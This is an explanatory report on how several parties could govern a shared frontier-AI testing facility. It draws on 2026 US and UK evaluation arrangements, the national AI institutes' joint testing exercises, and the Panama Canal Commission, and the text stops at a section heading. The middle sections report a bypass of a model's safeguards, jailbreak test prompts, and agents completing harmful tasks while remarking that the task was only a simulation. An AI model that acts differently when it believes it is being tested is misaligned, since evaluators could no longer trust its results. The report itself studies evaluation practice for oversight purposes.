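# Shared AI Testing Facilities: How Several Parties Can Govern One When One of Them Starts in Control

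## What a shared AI testing facility is and what there is to control

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what any developer can build at the time. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known ones. Companies and governments run evaluations of these models before and after release, mainly to look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

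A shared testing facility would be a site or secure computing environment where several parties, either states alone or states and companies, test AI models under common rules. No such facility appears in the public record as of December 2026. Today, company teams, private evaluation firms and national institutes test models, and some of them have run joint tests. The founders of a shared facility would probably have to build it around a party that already has the models, the computers or the legal power over both. This lead party would hold control at the start. The other members, its partners, would usually join with less testing capacity and expect their skill and authority to grow.

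### What an evaluation needs

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an evaluation in late 2026 that illustrates the work. Its staff built the computer network of an invented company with valuable research to protect, then had AI models try to break in. The test, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Two OpenAI models solved it, and the newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours and no human help. The institute had removed the safeguards that normally keep a model from assisting in attacks, so the models could do more than they would for an ordinary customer. The institute called the result a floor on the models' abilities. That is fair as a description of their skill, but the invented company had no human defenders, and a real one would have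 people trying to stop the attack.

A tester needs access to the model, often to a version that the public never gets. For many questions, it is enough to send requests to a model running on the developer's machines, so the tester never holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies these numbers has the model. Other questions require much more access. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators see model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

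A facility also needs computing power to run the model for hours at a time, test questions that the developer has not seen, and people who know both AI and the danger being tested for. Microsoft's head of responsible AI said in IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that national security tests depend on expertise that only government institutes and the agencies around them have. All of this has to be kept secure. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a stronger American testing centre, lists dedicated high-security computing facilities first among its requirements.

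### Who tests frontier models today

Developers test their own models and choose many of the outsiders who check them. Two governments also test models, but both depend on developers for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers and the outsiders they choose. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

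The American government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new wording matches an order of 29 September 2026, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), by which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage.

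In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. It also renegotiated similar 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI said in its announcement that developers frequently handed over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that evaluators from other agencies could take part, in classified settings if needed. All of these agreements are voluntary.

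AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, does comparable work and also gets access to models before launch. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with it in May. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The decisions someone must hold

Control of a testing facility consists of separate decisions that different parties can make. These are what the facility tests, who sees the weights, who runs the tests, who publishes the results, who admits new members, who pays, and who can cut off access. Some of these fall under design authority, the power to choose the tests, the method and the scoring. Others fall under infrastructure authority, the control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test runs on. Publication and admission don't fit well in either category, so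 a founding agreement that divided only design and infrastructure authority would leave them to whoever ran the facility.

The American arrangements of 2026 show how these powers can be divided. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, created a classified assessment of models' cyber skills. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the first selected firms receive it. CAISSI leads the unclassified evaluations.

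The US government now publishes less about AI testing. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework the same month but had not released it by September. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The companies being tested may therefore be able to read rules that the public cannot.

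The order provides for "trusted partners" who get early access to frontier models, but nobody has published the criteria for becoming one. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the companies' own lists of trusted partners would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation is voluntary.

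Funding matters more than it seems to. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. A company can fill such a gap. The same month, Anthropic promised government testers staff to work beside them and a significant allocation of computing power. The offer is useful, but it means the testers rely partly on equipment owned by the company they are testing.

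### Who can cut off access: June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government directed the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the government used the Commerce Department's national security export controls, and a US official confirmed the directive's origin in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

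Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The cause was a dispute about a test result. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, so that it pointed out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had the most to lose, and its account can't be checked against the government's letter, which gave no specifics. Anthropic trained a new filter anyway, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also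 blocks more harmless requests. CAISI, which is part of the department that had sent the letter, tested the old and new safeguards and, again by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

No agreed scale existed to settle the argument. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. Drafting the scale is a very pure form of design authority, and for now the companies under test are doing it.

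The power to cut off access came from export law, outside every testing agreement. Even if a shared facility in the United States had given partners equal votes on its board that week, the directive's wording would have required it to lock their staff out of Fable 5. That would have included AISI's testers, who had helped test the model's safeguards before launch. No voting rule inside a facility can prevent this. The host government would have to commit, by treaty or statute, to keep partners' access open or to close it only by an agreed procedure.

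### Four features of AI testing

States have jointly run canals, satellites, factories and a city, and those cases offer lessons about votes and handovers. How far each lesson applies here depends on whether the older case shared these features of AI testing.

1. The tested object can be copied, and nobody can undo a theft. Weights are a file. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines, strip out its safeguards and pass it on, and the owner still has the original and may notice nothing. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in June because the weights had stayed under its control. Had a copy left, no directive could have called it back.

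2. A party may sit in judgement on its own models. Companies do so whenever they evaluate what they sell, and governments do it at one remove. CAISSI's published tasks include evaluating American and foreign systems and also working for American dominance of international AI standards, which is an awkward pair of duties for a neutral examiner. The bias need not be in a model's favour, either. Some observers read the June directive as a further punishment of Anthropic, whose products Trump had ordered federal agencies to drop in February after a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

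3. The product is a finding, which is worth only the trust it earns, and a leaked test loses value. If the questions reach a developer, its model can train on the answers, and the score then measures memory. Hence the secrecy. But an outsider cannot check a secret test, so protecting the questions uses up some of the trust that gives the result its worth. The Federation of American Scientists' answer to the NSA's double role is to let federally funded research centres, which have secure sites and take no money from developers, assess the government's standards. That would help Americans to trust the result. It would do rather less for a foreign government.

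4. The skills and equipment that testing needs change within months. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. A partner that spends two years learning to run today's tests may graduate as an expert in tests that no longer separate one model from another.

### Why the lead party wants control and partners resist

A lead party's best argument is security, because each extra person or site with access adds to the risk of theft, and nobody can recover stolen weights. The US government reasoned similarly in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. It wanted to be sure the models were secure before partners received them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

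Speed is a weaker argument for control by one government than it first seems. Anthropic and the government agreed on a fix to Fable 5 in under three weeks, and a board that needed the consent of several governments might well have taken longer. But the government had also imposed the controls with immediate effect, in a letter that gave no details of its concern, and requiring a second party to approve that letter could have helped.

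Whoever pays for the secure computers and trains the staff will expect more control. On testing budgets alone, this favours Britain. The United States can claim the lead only by counting what its companies spend on building the models, or by pointing out that the models are under its law.

AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, but in September, despite its money and skill, it could not get a model that Washington wanted to see first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Britain regained access through another decision in Washington. The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and by December AISI was publishing results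 on OpenAI's newest model.

The partners also fear biased findings. A government that did not help design a test cannot tell whether a clean result reflects a safe model or a lenient examiner. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally, and critics worried that it might mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that the closer tie could bring the centre more money and prominence. A foreign partner would have far more reason to care about muted findings than about the centre's money or prominence.

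These worries do not all concern the same powers, which leaves some room for a bargain. Security depends mostly on who holds the infrastructure, meaning the weights and the machines, while bias enters mostly through the design of the tests. A lead party could keep the machines for years and still let partners choose and score tests from the first day. The partners would still depend on the lead party, which could turn the machines off.

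## Joint tests by national AI institutes, 2024 to 2025

The nearest working example of a shared testing facility is a network of ten members whose AI institutes have published three joint tests of AI models. The network owns no shared site or computers. In each exercise, a few institutes ran the main tests on their own systems, while other members supplied tasks, translations and analysis. The exercises therefore show how much partners can do when someone else controls the computers.

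### The network

AI safety institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes a forum for technical experts with four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members may run joint tests and share results "as appropriate". The founders set no voting rule, budget or shared site, and gave no member a right to test another's models. Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025, but in September 2026 the US government asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute.

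Shortly before the network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it was a group of organizations but not yet an organization itself, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They proposed core members with full votes, associate members without votes, and observers, which could include companies. They also proposed a small secretariat with permanent seats, probably for the United States and Britain. The network's public announcements since then mention a coordinator but no votes or membership tiers.

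Members could still block a decision. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the South Korean institute says that members discussed renaming the network in July 2025, after the American and British institutes had changed their own names, but dropped the idea because some members opposed it. The network changed its name in December, at a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and Britain took over the leading role from the United States.

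### The three exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The benchmarks were old and fairly easy, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model got 96.4% on school mathematics problems in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The three teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's answers. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

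A reading test with some unanswerable questions produced a wider spread, from 73.3 in the British test to 82.7 in the American one. The teams had deliberately given the model different instructions, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs. No team had made a mistake this time. An outsider who saw only one score could not have told how much of it was due to the tester rather than the model.

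Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. This part tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members translated about 700 prompts into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Singapore's institute ran two models with open weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages on Moonshot, its testing software, and wrote the guide for marking the answers. Members then marked the answers in the languages their staff knew, while Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems.

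*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of all. A third AI model also marked the answers, and it disagreed with the human markers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

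The Canadian staff who marked the Cantonese answers ran into a different problem, because whoever defines a harm also chooses which country's law applies. One prompt was meant to check whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe there.

Britain led the cybersecurity part. Its institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that France had built for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated the hacking tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 130,000 answers to the French benchmark's prompts alone.

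In July 2025 the network turned to testing AI agents, models that plan and use tools such as email or file storage to complete a task. Every member except the United States took part in the exercise, which was the network's largest, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and the tools were simulated, so the agents could not send real money or leak real passwords. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them.

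Singapore again ran the main tests and sent the results to the other members with marking guides. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, the larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. The figures are rough, because the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once and some tools broke after translation. In some runs an agent carried out the harmful task while writing that it was only a simulation, so it might not do the same in real use.

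Members other than Singapore ran more of the tests this time. France rewrote the instructions for the judge and tried them on a model running on its own machines. South Korea reran the tasks on six more models and at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Britain led the cybersecurity work, and Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran tests for it (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). These three started from identical settings and changed one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than anything else they changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.

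Seah and colleagues report that the performance of "Model E" fell at high temperatures and that "Model F" was steady. AISI's shorter published account reverses the two. Because the institutes hid the models' names, an outsider can't easily rerun the test to find out which account is right.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates design authority from infrastructure authority to determine which members of the network could run an evaluation without depending on anyone else. Sumaya Nur Adan had also co-written the 2024 proposal for membership tiers.

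Their version of design authority also covers deciding what counts as harm and writing up the findings. Its two levels are framework authority, which means setting the rules, and content authority, which means supplying tasks, data or languages under others' rules. Kenya's ten fraud tasks gave it only content authority, because Singapore's guides and judges still determined whether an agent passed.

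Adan and colleagues decided who held infrastructure authority by asking whether a provider could take the resources away. If a charity had paid for the computers with a grant, they counted the evaluator as holding that authority for the funded period. They counted free credits from a cloud company as partial authority, since the company could withdraw them.

They also recorded the terms on which evaluators got access, whether the test was rigorous and suited to local conditions, and how independent the evaluators were. Independence had four levels:

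- none, for an evaluator with no documented control over what to test, the running of the test or publication;
- minimal, for one that supplied content but could not run or continue the evaluation;
- partial, for one that controlled design and publication but relied on infrastructure that someone could withdraw;
- high, for one that controlled design, running and publication and was short only of resources.

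For their first set of evidence, they searched for African projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded every project separately, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Two of the 12 projects ran no models: one criticised a medical benchmark from OpenAI, and the other reviewed studies of AI in African universities. Two others were Kenya's roles in the network's 2025 exercises. The projects fell into four configurations, based on who held each kind of authority.

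| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | 4, including both Kenyan roles in the network |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or none in use | 5, including AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, fully or partly | 3, including Sunbird AI, a Ugandan developer of speech recognition |
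| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | None; the EU's AI Office held this position in the network's July 2025 exercise |

Some projects needed little money. A Barcelona team used images from hospitals in five African countries to test a model that reads ultrasound scans, and it needed only one ordinary graphics card. The hospitals could probably have afforded the card, but they had no part in the design, training or analysis. Ten African co-authors got credit for collecting images. Only two projects had high independence. Sunbird AI's study used about 20 hours of high-end computing, funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant, and a South African project on the sentiment of tweets ran on university computers and paid cloud services.

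Neither project tested a frontier model. Sunbird trained and tested its own speech models, and the South Africans adapted existing ones. No project in the sample had documented access to a company's model before release, or to the inner workings of a closed model. High independence is much easier to achieve when nobody else owns the model being tested, so these cases are limited evidence that a partner in a shared testing facility could achieve it.

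Adan and colleagues stress that design authority alone never raised independence above partial. They concede that this link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions, since they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They should have gone further. By their definitions, an evaluator that controls the design but relies on infrastructure that someone can withdraw is only partly independent, so the cases could not have come out differently. The study does establish how often projects fall into this position.

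Even that count depends on how the coders applied their rule about credits. They gave partial infrastructure authority to Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, partly because its investors' money offered some protection. They gave none to AfroBench, which relied on credits from Google and OpenAI, or to two similar projects that also depended on company credits. If the coders had given these three partial authority too, the three would move up to constrained independence, and only the two projects that ran no models would remain under dependent innovation.

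### Who ran the models

For their second set of evidence, Adan and colleagues studied the network itself, whose members are mostly rich, to see whether the African pattern came simply from a shortage of money. They made one record for each institute in each exercise, 29 in all because the United States missed the last exercise. Each record shows whether the institute led, whether it designed anything new and whether it ran models.

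| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Took no part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
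| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. "Contributed" means that an institute helped with tasks, translation, marking or analysis, and that there is no record of it running a model. The pilot's report names only the three leads, so seven of the 29 records are blank and the comparison rests on the other 22.

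Australia never led, but it ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no record of running a model. Canada translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for both languages and helped to study the hacking results. Canada is far richer than Kenya but was in a similar position, so income alone cannot explain which members ran models.

In February 2025, Kenya marked answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis. By July it was also helping to design the tests by writing tasks, a small example of a partner gaining authority in stages. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the July design, only Kenya's did not also run models. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no dedicated computing power.

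The table is also more encouraging for partners than Adan and colleagues conclude. In February 2025, one of the seven members that did not lead ran its own tests. In July, four of seven did. Two exercises are too few to prove a trend, and Japan moved from leading to contributing. Still, members that did not lead in one exercise could take a different role in the next.

In the July exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers. Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over it, though they accept that they cannot establish from their records that one caused the other.

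The evidence for this observation is thin. Only Kiswahili was the language of a weak member, since Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages and no Indian institute belongs to the network. In February the disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, though Japan was one of that exercise's leaders, and Kiswahili was among the four languages with disagreement of 5% or less. The safer lesson is that a facility has to check its automatic judges against people in every language it tests, whoever controls the judges.

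The whole study relies on published documents, and the leads wrote much of the reporting, so a partner may have done work that nobody recorded. The documents also can't show whether an institute chose its role. Canada and Kenya, for example, may have preferred to specialise in languages. Two of the network's exercises appear in both sets of evidence because Kenya took part in them, so the network is not a fully independent check on the African findings.

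### Whether lead institutes should run the tests

The pilot is a good argument for having one institute run everything, because three competent teams gave the same model the same school mathematics questions and their scores differed by 6.5 points until they had worked through each other's code. For the hacking tests of February 2025, the network agreed on instructions and software in advance, and its members reported that this saved time and made the answers easier to compare.

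However, the pilot also supports having several institutes run the same test. If Singapore had run the mathematics questions alone, its 89.9% result would have stood, because nobody would have had a reason to look for the fault. A common method made the later results comparable, and several institutes can share one. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office did so in July, when they started from the same settings on the same two models.

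The lead institutes also argue from security. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned in 2024 that companies might refuse to sign testing agreements with an institute that shared its results, and that governments would hesitate to share findings that touched on national security. They suggested keeping the most sensitive methods among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. That is sensible for unreleased models, but it doesn't explain the division of work in these exercises. The models in the first two had open weights, so Canada or Kenya could have downloaded them. In July, South Korea tested a model with closed weights, which shows that a partner can test such a model without having its weights.

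Adan and colleagues describe the members' position as participation without power. They argue that more access on the same terms would not help Kenya, because it still could not decide for itself what counts as a safety concern there or run the test. They want every participant to lead the work on at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and to have direct access to models and computing power. They also want participants to have written access terms that last several years, and the right to publish separately and keep using the tests they helped to build. Kenya's July role met none of these conditions in full.

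The demand for a leading role is the hardest to meet, because ten members with ten sets of scoring rules would bring back the problem that the pilot exposed. Members could instead agree on one scoring method and let each member lead the choice of tasks in its own area. This would give partners a say in the framework without making results impossible to compare. Direct access to models is easier to justify. For open models it requires only computing power, and South Korea has already shown that a partner can handle direct access to closed ones.

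### How close the exercises come to a shared facility

The exercises provide the least evidence about the theft of model weights. Most of the models were already public, so a thief had little to gain by stealing from the network, and its members never had to decide who could enter a room or log in to a system that held a secret model. A facility for unreleased models would have to decide this from the start.

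Some members did help evaluate models from their own countries. The American institute tested Meta's Llama, and France supplied a hacking benchmark for Mistral Large, a French model, and graded the French-language answers. The network made this less contentious by stating that the results were not verdicts on any system's safety and, in 2025, by hiding which model got which score. A facility could not take these steps if a government or company relied on its findings to decide on a release.

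Most of the test questions were also public, which let outsiders check them but also let developers train their models on them. By February 2026 members had still not agreed on how much evaluators should publish, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold data on subjects such as chemical weapons and hacking, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under that rule, the members that see the withheld data would have to vouch for the results to everyone else.

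The network's joint testing has also slowed, even as models have improved faster. It completed three exercises in less than a year, but Adan and colleagues found no later one by October 2026. Members instead finished a best-practice guide for outside evaluators in July 2026, which the network, since renamed and now abbreviated NAAIMES, intends as a complement to American guidance (NAAIMES, 2026). The agents of July 2025 did very badly on Cybench, but by late 2026 two OpenAI models had solved AISI's Zero Energy test. An institute that last practised with the network in 2025 therefore learned on agents far weaker than those it would now have to test.

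## The Panama Canal Commission, 1979 to 1999

The institutes in the network share the work of testing, but none has ever agreed to hand control of a facility to another. The United States agreed to transfer the Panama Canal to Panama, and did so on the date it had accepted more than 22 years earlier. The Panama Canal Commission, an American government agency with board members from both countries, ran the canal for the last 20 of those years. Part of its job was to prepare Panama to take over.

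A 1903 treaty gave the United States the right to build and run a canal across Panama, linking the Atlantic and the Pacific, and to control a strip of land on either side, the Canal Zone. The canal opened in 1914. In September 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two new treaties, which took effect on 1 October 1979. The *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977* returned the Canal Zone to Panama and let the United States run the canal until noon on 31 December 1999. The second, the Neutrality Treaty, has no end date and keeps the canal open to ships of all nations.

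### How the board worked

The two governments gave the Commission a board of five Americans and four Panamanians. According to Country Studies, a reference series on the world's countries, they fixed this ratio for the life of the treaty. Panama proposed its four members and the US president appointed them. The United States had to remove a Panamanian member if Panama asked. It could also dismiss one on its own initiative, but it had to consult Panama first, and Panama then proposed the successor.

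The treaty contained few other rules for the board, because the Commission was to be an agency under American law. The U.S. Congress wrote the rest two years after the signing, in the *Panama Canal Act of 1979*. The act placed the Commission under the Secretary of Defense and gave him, or an officer he chose, one of the American seats. It also required the American members to vote as the Secretary or that officer directed.

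Because of that instruction, the five Americans voted together, and Panama could not win any vote that the Pentagon opposed. If the Americans had voted freely, the four Panamanians would have needed to persuade only one of them to win. Congress wanted expert advice, so it required at least one American to know shipping, another ports or trade, and a third labour matters, but it did not want these experts to decide anything by themselves.

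The quorum rule further protected the American majority. At least five of the nine members had to be present, and most of those present had to be Americans. Five Americans could therefore hold a valid meeting alone, so Panama could not stop the board from meeting by staying away. If all four Panamanians came, all five Americans had to come too, because four out of eight is not a majority. In 1984, *Public Law 98-217* also let the Defense Department's member cast the vote of one absent member who had authorised it in writing.

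Panama had more power outside the board. Until 1999, a new canal between the oceans could be built in Panama only under the treaty or if both governments agreed. The United States could not negotiate with any other country in the Western Hemisphere for a rival route, and it needed Panama's consent to dig new locks with nuclear explosions. These restrictions worked like reserved matters, but they covered future projects. The Commission, the U.S. president and Congress still controlled tolls, budgets and hiring.

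The treaty also created three bodies, for canal policy, defence and the environment, each with equal numbers of American and Panamanian members. All three could only advise or coordinate, and Congress specified that the policy committee could not make the Commission start or stop anything. The two governments could take a disagreement about the treaty's meaning to arbitration only if both agreed to. The treaty therefore had no real rule for breaking a deadlock, and the American majority went on running the canal while a dispute lasted.

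### Training a replacement workforce

The treaty required the United States to train Panamanians for the canal's jobs and generally to recruit abroad only for skills that Panama lacked. The United States also had five years to cut the number of Americans kept on from the old canal company to at least 20% below the company's previous American workforce. It had to try to match the share of local staff that Panamanian law required of foreign companies. That share was 90%, according to *Implementing The Panama Canal Treaty Of 1977* (1980), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits government agencies for Congress.

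GAO reported that the Commission began by giving 11 extra points to Panamanian applicants who scored at least 70 on the entrance test. Managers could choose only among the three highest scorers. The Commission sent Panama quarterly reports on vacancies and projections for the next five years, so Panama could see which skills to train people in. It also expanded its apprenticeships and worked with Panama on scholarships to American maritime academies.

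These measures had two important limits. The extra points applied only to a first job, and senior officials opposed using them for promotions because they feared it would hurt morale. Foreigners hired after 1979 had to leave within five years, but the Commission exempted the pilots who guide ships through the canal. GAO questioned whether the measures together would raise the number of Panamanians at every level.

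The number of Panamanian pilots rose slowly, from four when the treaty took effect to 31 of 230 by 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The Commission's personnel director called pilots his principal concern. Panama needed about 200 Panamanian pilots in 20 years, and the usual source of recruits could not supply them, according to Moreno, in a presentation for the Panama Canal Pilots' Association. In July 1983 the Commission started a training programme for young ship's officers with a maritime academy degree and at least two years at sea, with nine trainees in the first class.

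Panamanians held a far larger share of all jobs than of pilot jobs. Americans held 1,281 of about 7,600 jobs in 1986, so Panamanians can have held at most about 83%. In September 1989, Panamanians held 6,513 of 7,584 permanent posts, or 85.9%, according to the Panama Canal Commission's *Annual Report, Fiscal Year Ended September 30, 1989*.

The same report shows that Americans held about one in eight permanent posts but received 28% of the Commission's payroll ($56.9 million of $200.5 million). Some of that gap came from extra pay and benefits for people recruited abroad, but some came from Americans' higher rank. Panamanians' 86% share of the staff therefore overstated how much of the skilled work they were doing.

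The Commission was still short of the 90% goal in 1989. By October 1999, Panamanians held 97% of about 9,000 jobs, according to MarineLink's *Panama Canal To Be Run As Business After Handover*. The Panama Canal Authority's *Canal improves safety record*, an undated page from after the transfer, reports that 264 of 289 pilots (91%) were Panamanian. Apprenticeships supplied over 1,300 skilled workers between 1979 and 2001, according to the Panama Canal Authority (2001).

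### The crisis of 1988 and 1989

The arrangement had to survive a collapse in relations between its two parties. General Manuel Noriega controlled Panama in the late 1980s, and by 1989 his quarrel with Washington had lasted more than two years. His police harassed canal employees. The Commission's fire service answered 101 bomb threats in the 1989 financial year, up from 42 the year before.

The United States withheld the money it owed Panama for public services in the canal area. In September 1988 Panama, short of funds, cut rubbish collection there from three times a week to once. The Commission handed out bins and plastic bags and sprayed insecticide to control flies. GAO could not complete its required audit for 1988 because of the unrest and planned no more audits until conditions improved, according to its *Panama Canal Commission's Financial Statements for 1988*. American control of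 the board did not secure the everyday services or outside audits that the Commission relied on.

The number of Panamanians on the board also fell. The Commission's list for September 1989 names five Americans and only two Panamanians. The board could still act under the quorum rule, and that year it recommended a 9.8% rise in tolls, which the US president approved.

In December 1989 American forces invaded Panama and removed Noriega. The Panama Canal Commission's *Annual Report, Fiscal Year Ended September 30, 1990* found no sign that the crisis or the invasion had much affected traffic. The Commission had an interest in saying so, but its counts are hard to doubt because it charged nearly every ship a toll. Ocean-going ships made 12,318 trips in 1988, 12,075 in 1989 and 12,052 in 1990, and the Commission blamed the first drop largely on slower American and Japanese growth. Ships' average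 time in canal waters fell from 21.9 hours in 1988 to 17.4 in 1989.

Cooperation between working staff partly explains this resilience. In 1989, while the two governments were barely cooperating, canal firefighters held ten formal training sessions with Panama's fire service, twice as many as the year before. The canal's users paid some of the cost of the crisis through a temporary 20% surcharge on tug and line-handling services in 1990 and early 1991.

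### A Panamanian administrator under an American board

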